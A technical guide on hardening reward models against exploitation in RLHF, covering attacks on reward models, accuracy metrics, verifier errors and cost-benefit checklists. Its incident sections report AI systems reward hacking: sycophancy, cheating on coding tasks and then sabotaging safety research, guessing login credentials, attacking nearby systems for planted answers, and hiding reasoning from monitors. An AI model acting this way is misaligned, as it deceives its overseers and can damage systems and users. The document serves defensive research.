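A hardened reward model can resist the attack used in training while remaining vulnerable to others. Training against gradient-guided swaps reduced the success rate of those swaps by 27 percentage points, but reduced the success rate of model-proposed swaps by only 2. A developer can check for this by using at least one type of attack only for testing. If the success rate falls sharply for the training attacks and hardly at all for the held-out attack, the reward model has learned to recognize particular edits.

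The detector had a similar limit. Beigi and colleagues measured how often it ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 50% is chance. Detectors trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored 75% to 77% on each other's exploit, but only 55% to 58% on test gaming. A detector trained on test gaming scored 84% on it.

A model that has overfit can look robust when tested with weak attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained a search model against simple edits, then tested it with a weaker and a stronger attack. With up to 128 steps and a narrow search, training appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. With up to 512 steps and a wider search, the rate fell only from nearly 100% to 78%. The stronger attack is the more relevant test because a long policy-training run gives the policy many chances to find a weakness.

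Adv-RM's stopping rule has a related weakness. When the attack fails after two rounds, the reward model may be robust, or the attack may be unable to find the remaining exploits. It can't find any that R₂ also overrates. Running the attack again with a second reward model from a different family, trained on different comparisons, would be a stronger test, as would using a new attack policy that starts from another language model.

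Overfitting can also make the reward model reject good answers that resemble exploits. It might underrate poems after training on exploits that lack punctuation, or answers that begin by restating the question after training on exploits that echo the prompt. Standard benchmarks may contain too few such answers to reveal the problem. Developers can collect good responses that share a surface feature with the exploits, pair them with worse responses that lack it, and compare preference accuracy on these pairs before and after each round.

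## What a change in preference accuracy says about the trained policy

Hardening a reward model usually changes its preference accuracy by no more than a point or two, as in the tests by Tamber and colleagues. A developer who sees such a change has to judge whether it is real or just noise, and how it will affect the trained policy.

Chance can produce a one-point change in accuracy. Suppose a test set has 2,000 comparisons and hardening changes the reward model's verdict on 200 of them, correcting 90 and making 110 wrong. Accuracy falls by one point. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 14, so a difference of 20 could easily be due to chance. If only 40 verdicts changed, with 10 corrected and 30 made wrong, accuracy would also fall by one point, but the standard deviation would be about 6,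 so the drop would probably not be due to chance.

### What a point is worth if the errors are random

Suppose that the gold rewards and proxy scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For pairs of these responses,

preference accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the gold reward has standard deviation σ, the optimal policy at a KL divergence of K nats gains ρσ√(2K) in gold reward. At equal KL, the gain is therefore proportional to ρ, which makes the effect of losing one point of accuracy easy to compute.

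| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Gain lost at equal KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 59% | 0.31 to 0.28 | 9.7% |
| 70% to 69% | 0.59 to 0.56 | 4.4% |
| 80% to 79% | 0.81 to 0.79 | 2.3% |
| 90% to 89% | 0.95 to 0.94 | 1.1% |

These figures assume correct labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a one-point change in measured accuracy reflects a two-point change in true accuracy.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) derives a similar relationship for random errors and compares it with best-of-n sampling results. Some reward models were far from the predicted curve, probably because their errors were not random. The table is a reasonable first guess for a reward model without serious exploits, but it doesn't predict how soon a policy will find one.

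### How well accuracy has predicted policy quality

Preference accuracy predicts results best when the reward model is used for best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where most items require picking the one correct response out of four. Each model also chose the best of 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's average *RewardBench 2* score and the average score of the responses it chose was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same tendency for code and mathematics with a 13-billion-parameter policy.

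The relationship was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 of the reward models and recorded the best checkpoint for each. The policy scored 54.1 before training. (The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own model family | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
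| Three deliberately weak ones from that family | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from that family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on a different Llama model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy, so a one-point difference means very little. For best-of-16 sampling, each additional benchmark point in this group was associated with about 0.2 more points of task score, but most of that trend comes from the lowest-scoring model.

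The models in the last row were the best for best-of-n sampling and among the worst for PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's starting point and the policy's. They advise developers to copy a top model's training recipe rather than use the model itself. The same caution applies to hardened reward models published by others. These PPO results also describe peak quality, so they would not show the main benefit of hardening, which is often that quality declines later.

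In a more controlled test, Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured a policy's quality as its gain in gold reward divided by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. This was probably an easier test than comparing a reward model with its hardened version, because the models differed in how noisy their labels were.

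How well accuracy predicted quality also depended on the test pairs. The most predictive pairs matched a top-ranked response with a middling one for PPO, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n sampling. PPO pushes the policy further from its starting point, so it depends more on how the reward model ranks good responses. Accuracy on a test set full of obviously bad answers could therefore improve after hardening even if the reward model got worse at ranking good responses.

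Results are weaker still where people's tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its scores had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. If only six were ranked, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic answer checkers and reports similar evidence. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, replacing a checker with a far more accurate one raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points. Accuracy can identify a reward model that is too poor to use, but in reinforcement learning it is a weak guide to small differences between decent ones.

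### Why a more accurate reward model can slow learning

Part of the reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If the policy's usual responses to a prompt all score nearly the same, none scores far above the average, so each update is small even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

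(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy. Reducing the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly during training.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a single good response a much higher score than all the others, so its ranking of the rest hardly matters. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and similar scores to another's. These two results assume a simplified policy with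 a separate parameter for every response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. For best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a large reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models after scaling their scores to a common range.

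| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six models and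 depend partly on including the squeezed one.

In the first two passes, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Reward variance therefore matters most when the number of training steps limits the run, and accuracy matters more when KL divergence does.

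High variance alone does not guarantee a higher gold reward. In a second experiment with four published reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy tested. It raised the proxy reward most, but this did not lead to a higher gold reward.

Hardening could reduce reward variance without affecting accuracy. Suppose ordinary responses have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and hardening moves exploits to 10 points below their average. If a developer then rescales the scores to unit variance on a test set in which 5% of responses are exploits, the variance among ordinary responses falls to 0.18. The minimum training time rises by nearly 80% under the cube-root rule. Rescaling on the policy's ordinary responses instead would avoid this. Razin and colleagues did not test hardened reward models, so how often this happens is unknown.

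### Uniform and selective conservatism

A reward model that shrinks every score by the same factor is easy to correct. Suppose the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the reward model's score is the gold reward multiplied by c. By the exact solution for the optimal policy, training with a KL coefficient of β shifts this distribution upwards without changing its width, so that

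gain in gold reward = cσ²/β

KL divergence = c²σ²/(2β²)

With σ² = 1 and β = 0.5, correct scores give a gain of 2 at 2 nats, and halving every score reduces this to a gain of 1 at 0.5 nats. Halving β as well restores the original figures. Preference accuracy is the same in all three cases. Under GRPO, which usually divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, uniform shrinking has almost no effect.

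However, scaling up the scores does not always fix low reward variance. When the scores barely differ, random noise can dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and scaling amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling did not change their results.

Giving particular good answers too low a reward does lasting damage. In an invented example, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% and an excellent but unusual one 1%, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 3. One conservative reward model halves all three scores. Another scores the first two answers correctly but gives the excellent one only 0.5. The table shows the optimal policy's expected gold reward.

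| KL coefficient | Correct scores | All scores halved | Excellent answer marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 2.99 | 2.28 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At a coefficient of 0.5, the two conservative models look about equally bad. Lowering the coefficient fixes the first but leaves the second at a reward of about 1, because its policy learns to prefer the good answer to the excellent one. Yet the second model misranks only pairs of a good and an excellent answer, which make up 1% of the pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, so its accuracy is 99%. A one-point drop in accuracy can therefore accompany the loss of two thirds of the achievable reward, just as the ensembles described earlier had equal accuracy but behaved differently under optimization.

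### Good answers that score low

Automatic verifiers offer more direct evidence of what happens when good answers score low. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program or model checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. A false negative is a correct answer that gets 0, and a false positive is an incorrect answer that gets 1. If both errors strike at random, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 1 to

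J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With 20% false negatives and no false positives, J is 0.8, so random false negatives act like uniform shrinking with c = 0.8. If the false negatives depend on the kind of answer, the shrinking is selective.

Rejections of correct answers are common. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Some reward models also reject a large share of correct answers. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model accepted only 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39% of correct ones.

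Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker rejected these most often because of differences in language, formatting and notation. False negatives also removed useful prompts during GRPO training, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers get the same reward. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, while more careful labelling by language models found none for 35%. The policy had solved the other 15% of prompts at least once and got no credit.

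To fix this, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to re-examine rejected answers, which added 6% to training time. The table shows the resulting accuracy on problems chosen because their answers are hard to check, and the average accuracy on three standard mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Problems | Rule-based checker | With re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard to check | 58.6% | 68.7% |
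| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard to check | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement was on the kind of problem where the checker had been rejecting correct answers. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have concluded that these false negatives hardly mattered. The training questions were known to produce false negatives, which exaggerates the effect. The rule-based checker also graded the standard benchmarks, which may hide some of the effect there.

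The damage lasts when the policy has no other way to give the same answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark. The policies stopped using the mark and eventually did about as well as with an accurate verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in which a checker rejected English and the policy switched to Chinese, which would keep the arithmetic right but make the answers useless to most English speakers. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers across a whole domain, accuracy levelled off below its normal value. By the same reasoning, a hardened reward model that penalizes restating the question should do little harm, but one that penalizes unconventional solutions could stop the policy from learning them.

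False negatives are often the most valuable answers. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. Overall accuracy would barely reflect the high rejection rate on hard problems if the test set contained few correct answers to them.

Accuracy also counts false positives and false negatives equally, although false positives usually do more harm. In a code-generation study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Egashira and colleagues found larger effects when the policy could learn to trigger the false positives. In one comparison, training collapsed with one verifier but only plateaued with another that made the same kind of error more often.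 A hardened reward model that loses a point of accuracy by underrating some good answers, but no longer overrates an exploit, may well produce a better policy.

#### Training answers to be easy to check

A cautious checker can also affect correctness indirectly, by changing how the policy writes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a model one-thousandth its size could check. Depending on the prompt, the larger model tried to write either correct and convincing solutions or incorrect ones that were equally convincing. The smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and the cycle repeated several times.

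Within each round, solutions from the correct-solution role became steadily more convincing to the checker, but their accuracy fell towards the end. The paper suggests that this may be because both roles shared the same weights, so learning to write wrong solutions could have made the model worse at writing correct ones. If so, the drop came more from how the attacker was trained than from the demand for checkable answers. Accuracy still improved over the full series of rounds. When the checker was another ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak solutions that were also hard to follow.

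### Checks to run alongside accuracy

The following checks are roughly in order of increasing compute and labelling:

1. Count the verdicts that hardening changed in each direction, and compare the difference with the square root of the total number of changes. If it is less than about twice as large, chance could explain it.
2. Compare the spread of scores within each prompt before and after hardening, using the policy's own responses. A much narrower spread predicts slower training at the same settings.
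3. For the same responses, fit a straight line that predicts the hardened score from the original one, with a separate starting point for each prompt. Multiply β by the line's slope to correct for uniform shrinking. Then read the responses furthest below the line, since these are the ones that hardening has singled out.
4. Measure accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses, including pairs of a very good response and a decent one.
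5. Collect answers known to be good or bad, and record how often the reward model underrates the good ones and overrates the bad ones. Keep the two rates separate, and split them by difficulty and style. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, because the errors can change as the policy does.
6. Use both reward models for best-of-n sampling from the policy, and have an independent judge compare the chosen responses.
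7. Train the actual policy briefly with each reward model, tuning β separately for each, and have the judge compare several checkpoints. For PPO, this is the only check here that tests the reward model and the policy together under optimization.

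## Deciding whether and how far to harden

To decide whether a safeguard is worth adding, a developer needs to know how much harm an exploited reward could do and how likely that harm is. In most experiments, the only harm is a worse summary or chat reply. Released models have had more serious failures, but their developers rarely publish figures for the damage.

### What exploited rewards have cost

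In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

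OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

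Most of the safeguards described earlier would probably have done little to prevent this. Users liked the flattering answers, so every member of an ensemble trained on their ratings would have scored those answers highly. Capping the new reward or giving it less weight might have worked better because the main reward would have kept more influence.

In a milder case that lasted much longer, OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets the company later checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

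The habit of talking about goblins spread to responses without the personality, and some of the model's own responses containing it entered the data for later fine-tuning. OpenAI first measured the increase in November 2025. It eventually removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too. This habit is harmless, but a dangerous one could spread from one model to the next in the same way.

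Exploits can do more damage when the model is an agent that runs code and uses other tools. But agents' rewards often come from automatic tests instead of a learned reward model, so agents' exploits are better evidence of the harm exploits can do than of how well a hardened reward model would prevent it.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, learning to cheat made the model much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. That method limits the spread of bad behaviour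 but does not fix the exploit, and Rogero notes that later work found gaps in the protection.

A similar but less severe problem occurred in the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in tasks outside its training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the affected ones from later training runs.

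OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on a test of cheating. OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted a second answer in nearby systems that the model had no legitimate reason to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. OpenAI had penalized cheating on other tasks during Astra's training, which may explain part of the difference. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalties' effect.

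### What hardening cost in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured both the benefit and the downside of hardening in the same experiment. Thaman gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The tasks allowed kinds of cheating that are common in real tests. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them instead. An agent can cheat and still give the right answer, so Thaman scored success and cheating separately.

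He then hardened the environment in four ways, first one at a time and then all together.

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Unhardened | 6.5% |
| Randomized file names and intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent had done each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Grader protected and outside the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure had blocked its share of exploits independently of the others, 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. With the measures combined, the actual share was slightly lower, so a developer who can use only one or two of them should expect much less protection.

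Agents solved 83.2% of the tasks in the unhardened environment and 82.8% in the fully hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published confidence intervals imply roughly 3,600 runs in each environment, so the true drop could be as large as about 2 percentage points.

Hardening probably did so little harm here because, unlike a pessimistic reward, it removed shortcuts without changing how answers were scored. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it does not measure what a policy would learn by training in a hardened environment.

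Thaman also gave the models harder versions of the same tasks with the same shortcuts. Honest solutions to these took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model cheated more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor reason not to harden the reward for more difficult ones.

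The amount of reinforcement learning seems to matter as well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, cheated in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that pretrained model but relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers, cheated in 0.6%. The two models' training differed in other ways, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the cheating rate.

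### A break-even calculation

The win rates in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* make it possible to estimate when hardening pays. Suppose a developer plans to train with a KL penalty and is choosing between the ordinary reward model and the pessimistic one. If the penalty holds, the win rates are 40.2% and 36.0%, so hardening costs 4.2 points. If the penalty fails completely and training proceeds as if there were none, the rates are 7.2% and 40.8%, so hardening saves 33.6 points. With p for the chance of failure, hardening pays when

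p · 33.6 > (1 − p) · 4.2

This gives p > 4.2 / (4.2 + 33.6), or about 11%.

If retuning the KL coefficient for the pessimistic model halved the 4.2-point cost, the break-even chance would fall to 6%. The 33.6-point saving applies only to a complete failure. If the penalty were only somewhat too weak, leaving the ordinary model's policy at 30% and the pessimistic model's at 36%, hardening would save 6 points and the break-even chance would rise to 41%.

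The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the failure. Suppose instead that a developer detects some failures of the ordinary run and repeats the run with a working penalty, which restores the 40.2% win rate. Hardening then saves only 0.6 points in those cases. Leaving out the cost of the repeated run, the break-even chance becomes:

| Share of failures detected | Break-even chance of failure |
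|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 90% | 52% |

Good monitoring can therefore replace much of the hardening when the only harm is a bad model that never reaches users.

Few developers can estimate the chance of failure precisely. If 20 similar runs have all gone well, the true chance could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 11% takes 26 successful runs. A longer run or a new reward model also makes the earlier record less relevant.

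A developer can use the same win rates to decide whether to drop the KL penalty after hardening. Dropping it raises the win rate of the pessimistic model's policy by 4.8 points. But if the pessimistic model is as exploitable as the ordinary one, dropping the penalty lowers the win rate from 40.2% to 7.2%, a loss of 33 points. Dropping the penalty therefore raises the expected win rate only if the chance that the model is this exploitable is below about 13%.

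#### When an exploit does wider harm

A win rate counts a policy that gives dangerous advice the same as one that writes a clumsy summary. To include wider harm, let h be the extra harm from a failure, in the same units as the win rate. Hardening then pays when

p > 4.2 / (4.2 + 33.6 + h)

A developer who sets h at 1,000 considers the failure as bad as losing 10 points of win rate on each of 100 models.

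| Extra harm h | Break-even chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% |

For severe harms, a loss of a few points hardly matters, so the decision depends on whether hardening would prevent the harm. Only the harm it prevents should count towards h. If the full harm is 1,000 but hardening would prevent just a tenth of it, h is 100 and the break-even chance is 3.0%. If the hardened reward model shares the error, such as rewarding flattery because it learned from the same ratings, hardening prevents none of the harm and only loses points, however severe the harm is.

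### Other uses of the same money

A larger reward model usually delays overoptimization. It doesn't reliably remove exploits, as Tamber and colleagues showed by attacking published reward models. Using a larger model is a reasonable first step for a developer whose reward model makes many unrelated mistakes, but a poor way to fix a single known exploit.

Additional comparisons help most when the developer has very few, and the benefit grows slowly after that. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, going from 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gold reward by about 7%, if the policy can drift far enough to use the extra information.

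#### Fresh comparisons and retraining during the run

New comparisons are more useful when they cover the current policy's responses and the developer uses them to retrain the reward model during the run. They can lower scores that are too high and raise the score of an excellent answer that the reward model underrates, whereas a pessimistic penalty can only lower scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* notes that collecting data during training costs more but lets a developer cover high-quality policies that a fixed dataset misses.

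In the earlier extrapolation from Gao and colleagues' curve, splitting a run into two rounds added 0.94 to a gold reward of 1.36. Each further doubling of the rounds would add another 0.94. The first extra round therefore adds the most per round of labelling, since going from four rounds to eight takes four more rounds for the same gain.

Adversarial training can cost about as much as collecting a similar number of new human comparisons, depending on the price of a comparison. Adv-RM added 448 A100-hours to an ordinary project. At hypothetical prices of $2 per A100-hour and $1 per comparison, the same money would buy about 900 human comparisons, close to the roughly 1,000 pairs that Adv-RM added automatically. At $5 per comparison, it would buy only about 180. A developer could collect these comparisons on responses that the reward model scores highest but an independent judge scores low.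 It is not known whether this would protect as well as Adv-RM.

Fresh data can also introduce exploits. The GPT-4o update added newer data and user feedback, and that feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. In the goblin case, the habit entered later training data through the policy's outputs. Developers should check new comparisons for rewarded habits before retraining, and have people judge accuracy and usefulness separately from how pleasant an answer is.

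#### Checkable rewards and rubrics

A developer can avoid many of a learned reward model's errors when a program can check the answer, but the policy may exploit the check instead. Rogero cites an audit in which the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 runs of a Claude model on a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. For checkable tasks, hardening mostly means protecting the answers and tests, as in Thaman's experiment. The check may also reject correct answers, as the mathematics checkers did when the notation was unusual.

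For open-ended answers, developers can have a model grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. On HealthBench, a rubric-based test of health advice, OpenAI reports 58.7 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 55.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were shorter. After a correction for length, both scored 57.0. The correction deducts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, whether the extra text is padding or useful advice, so a training reward with the same deduction would discourage both.

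#### Instructions after training

Changing a released model's instructions takes almost no effort, and OpenAI did this first in response to the sycophantic update. In deliberately difficult simulations of office work, instructions on when to ask for the user's approval cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was already low.

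Instructions are less dependable when a model has a habit of cheating. According to Rogero, in a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the rate of cheating was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

### When light hardening is enough

Light hardening here means a tuned KL penalty, saved checkpoints, an independent judge and perhaps a cap on the reward. It suits projects in which optimization is weak, people monitor the results, and mistakes are easy to undo. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, rarely selects an exploit that the reference policy almost never produces. Light hardening might also suit a short training run on a company's internal summarization tool, since staff can compare summaries with the originals and the developer can restore the previous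 model the same day.

Such a developer gains little from a very conservative reward. Early in training, the ordinary reward model is usually reliable enough, and lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers mostly delays improvement. Money spent on better comparisons or an independent judge will also help with the next model.

The main objection to light hardening is that a developer may detect a failure later than expected and be unable to undo it completely. OpenAI took days to withdraw the GPT-4o update but several months to find the source of the goblins, and by then a new model was in training. Reverting to an old model doesn't remove an exploit from data that other models have already learned from. Light hardening is therefore much safer if the developer keeps a record of which outputs enter later training data.

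Monitoring can fail as well. In Thaman's benchmark, the model's reasoning contained no explicit rationale for 28% of exploits, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably have missed them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Monitoring all its tool use also takes significant compute. After several incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment that severe. A developer who justifies light hardening by an 80% or 90% detection rate should test that rate with planted exploits, including some that the monitor's designers haven't seen.

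### When heavy hardening is worth its cost

Heavy hardening adds changes to the reward model, such as an ensemble, a pessimistic reward or adversarial training, and then tests the result with attacks not used in training. It makes sense when training is long enough for the policy to find rare errors, nobody will check most outputs, or one bad output could do serious damage. For a policy that controls software or gives medical advice, a small chance of severe harm can outweigh several points of win rate.

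These conditions often occur together. An agent that works for hours on a difficult task has had a lot of reinforcement learning, produces more text than people can read, and may have access to systems it could damage. Thaman's results for harder tasks suggest that exploits also become more common in this setting.

The best objection is that closing the obvious exploits can leave subtler ones and give the developer false confidence. Rogero describes agents that looked for another route when developers blocked the first. In one case, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training before a crash exposed it. The company fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found a new way to use the same system. Using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward carries a similar risk, because the policy may learn to hide its reasoning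 and keep cheating.

This is a reason to test hardened rewards more thoroughly, but hardening can still help. In Thaman's experiment, exploits fell by 88% overall, so agents didn't replace every blocked shortcut with another. But he expects diminishing returns as models improve, and the agents in his test had not trained against the hardened environment. For severe harms, a developer should also limit what the policy can access, because those limits still help when the reward is wrong.

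### A checklist

1. Write down the worst likely result of an undetected exploit, who would notice it, and how long it would take to undo, including its removal from later training data.
2. Train a policy with the ordinary reward model and a well-tuned KL penalty. Save checkpoints and have an independent judge compare them.
3. If quality is still rising at the planned end of training and the worst likely result is mild, keep this setup and go to step 8.
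4. Otherwise, read the highest-scoring responses from the last checkpoint and find the cause of each exploit. It may be a mistake by the reward model, a flaw in an automatic check, or something that people actually prefer in the comparisons.
5. Fix the cause directly where possible. Repair or remove a flawed check. If people's preferences are the problem, change the labelling instructions or the weight of that reward instead of adding an ensemble trained on the same comparisons.
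6. If the reward model is still exploitable, add one safeguard at a time and retune the KL coefficient after each. Include one run without a KL penalty. Compare the policies at their best checkpoints and at the end of training, and check how often the new reward demotes good but unusual answers.
7. Repeat the break-even calculation with these results, using a range of plausible failure rates instead of one estimate.
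8. Before release, attack the reward with a method that played no part in training, and have experts use the model freely. Decide in advance which results will stop the release. OpenAI now treats problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when its user tests look good.
9. Keep checking after release, and repeat the process when the tasks get harder, training gets longer or the reward changes.

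The following signs help a developer adjust the amount of hardening:

| What to check | Too little hardening | Too much hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Quality during training | Peaks early, then falls | Keeps rising but stays below the ordinary run's peak |
| Highest-scoring responses | Many use the same trick | Nearly all are safe, ordinary answers |
| Good but unusual answers | Score well, but so do bad answers with the same features | Score below mediocre familiar ones |
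| An attack not used in training | Still succeeds about as often as before | Rarely succeeds, but the reward model also rejects more good answers |
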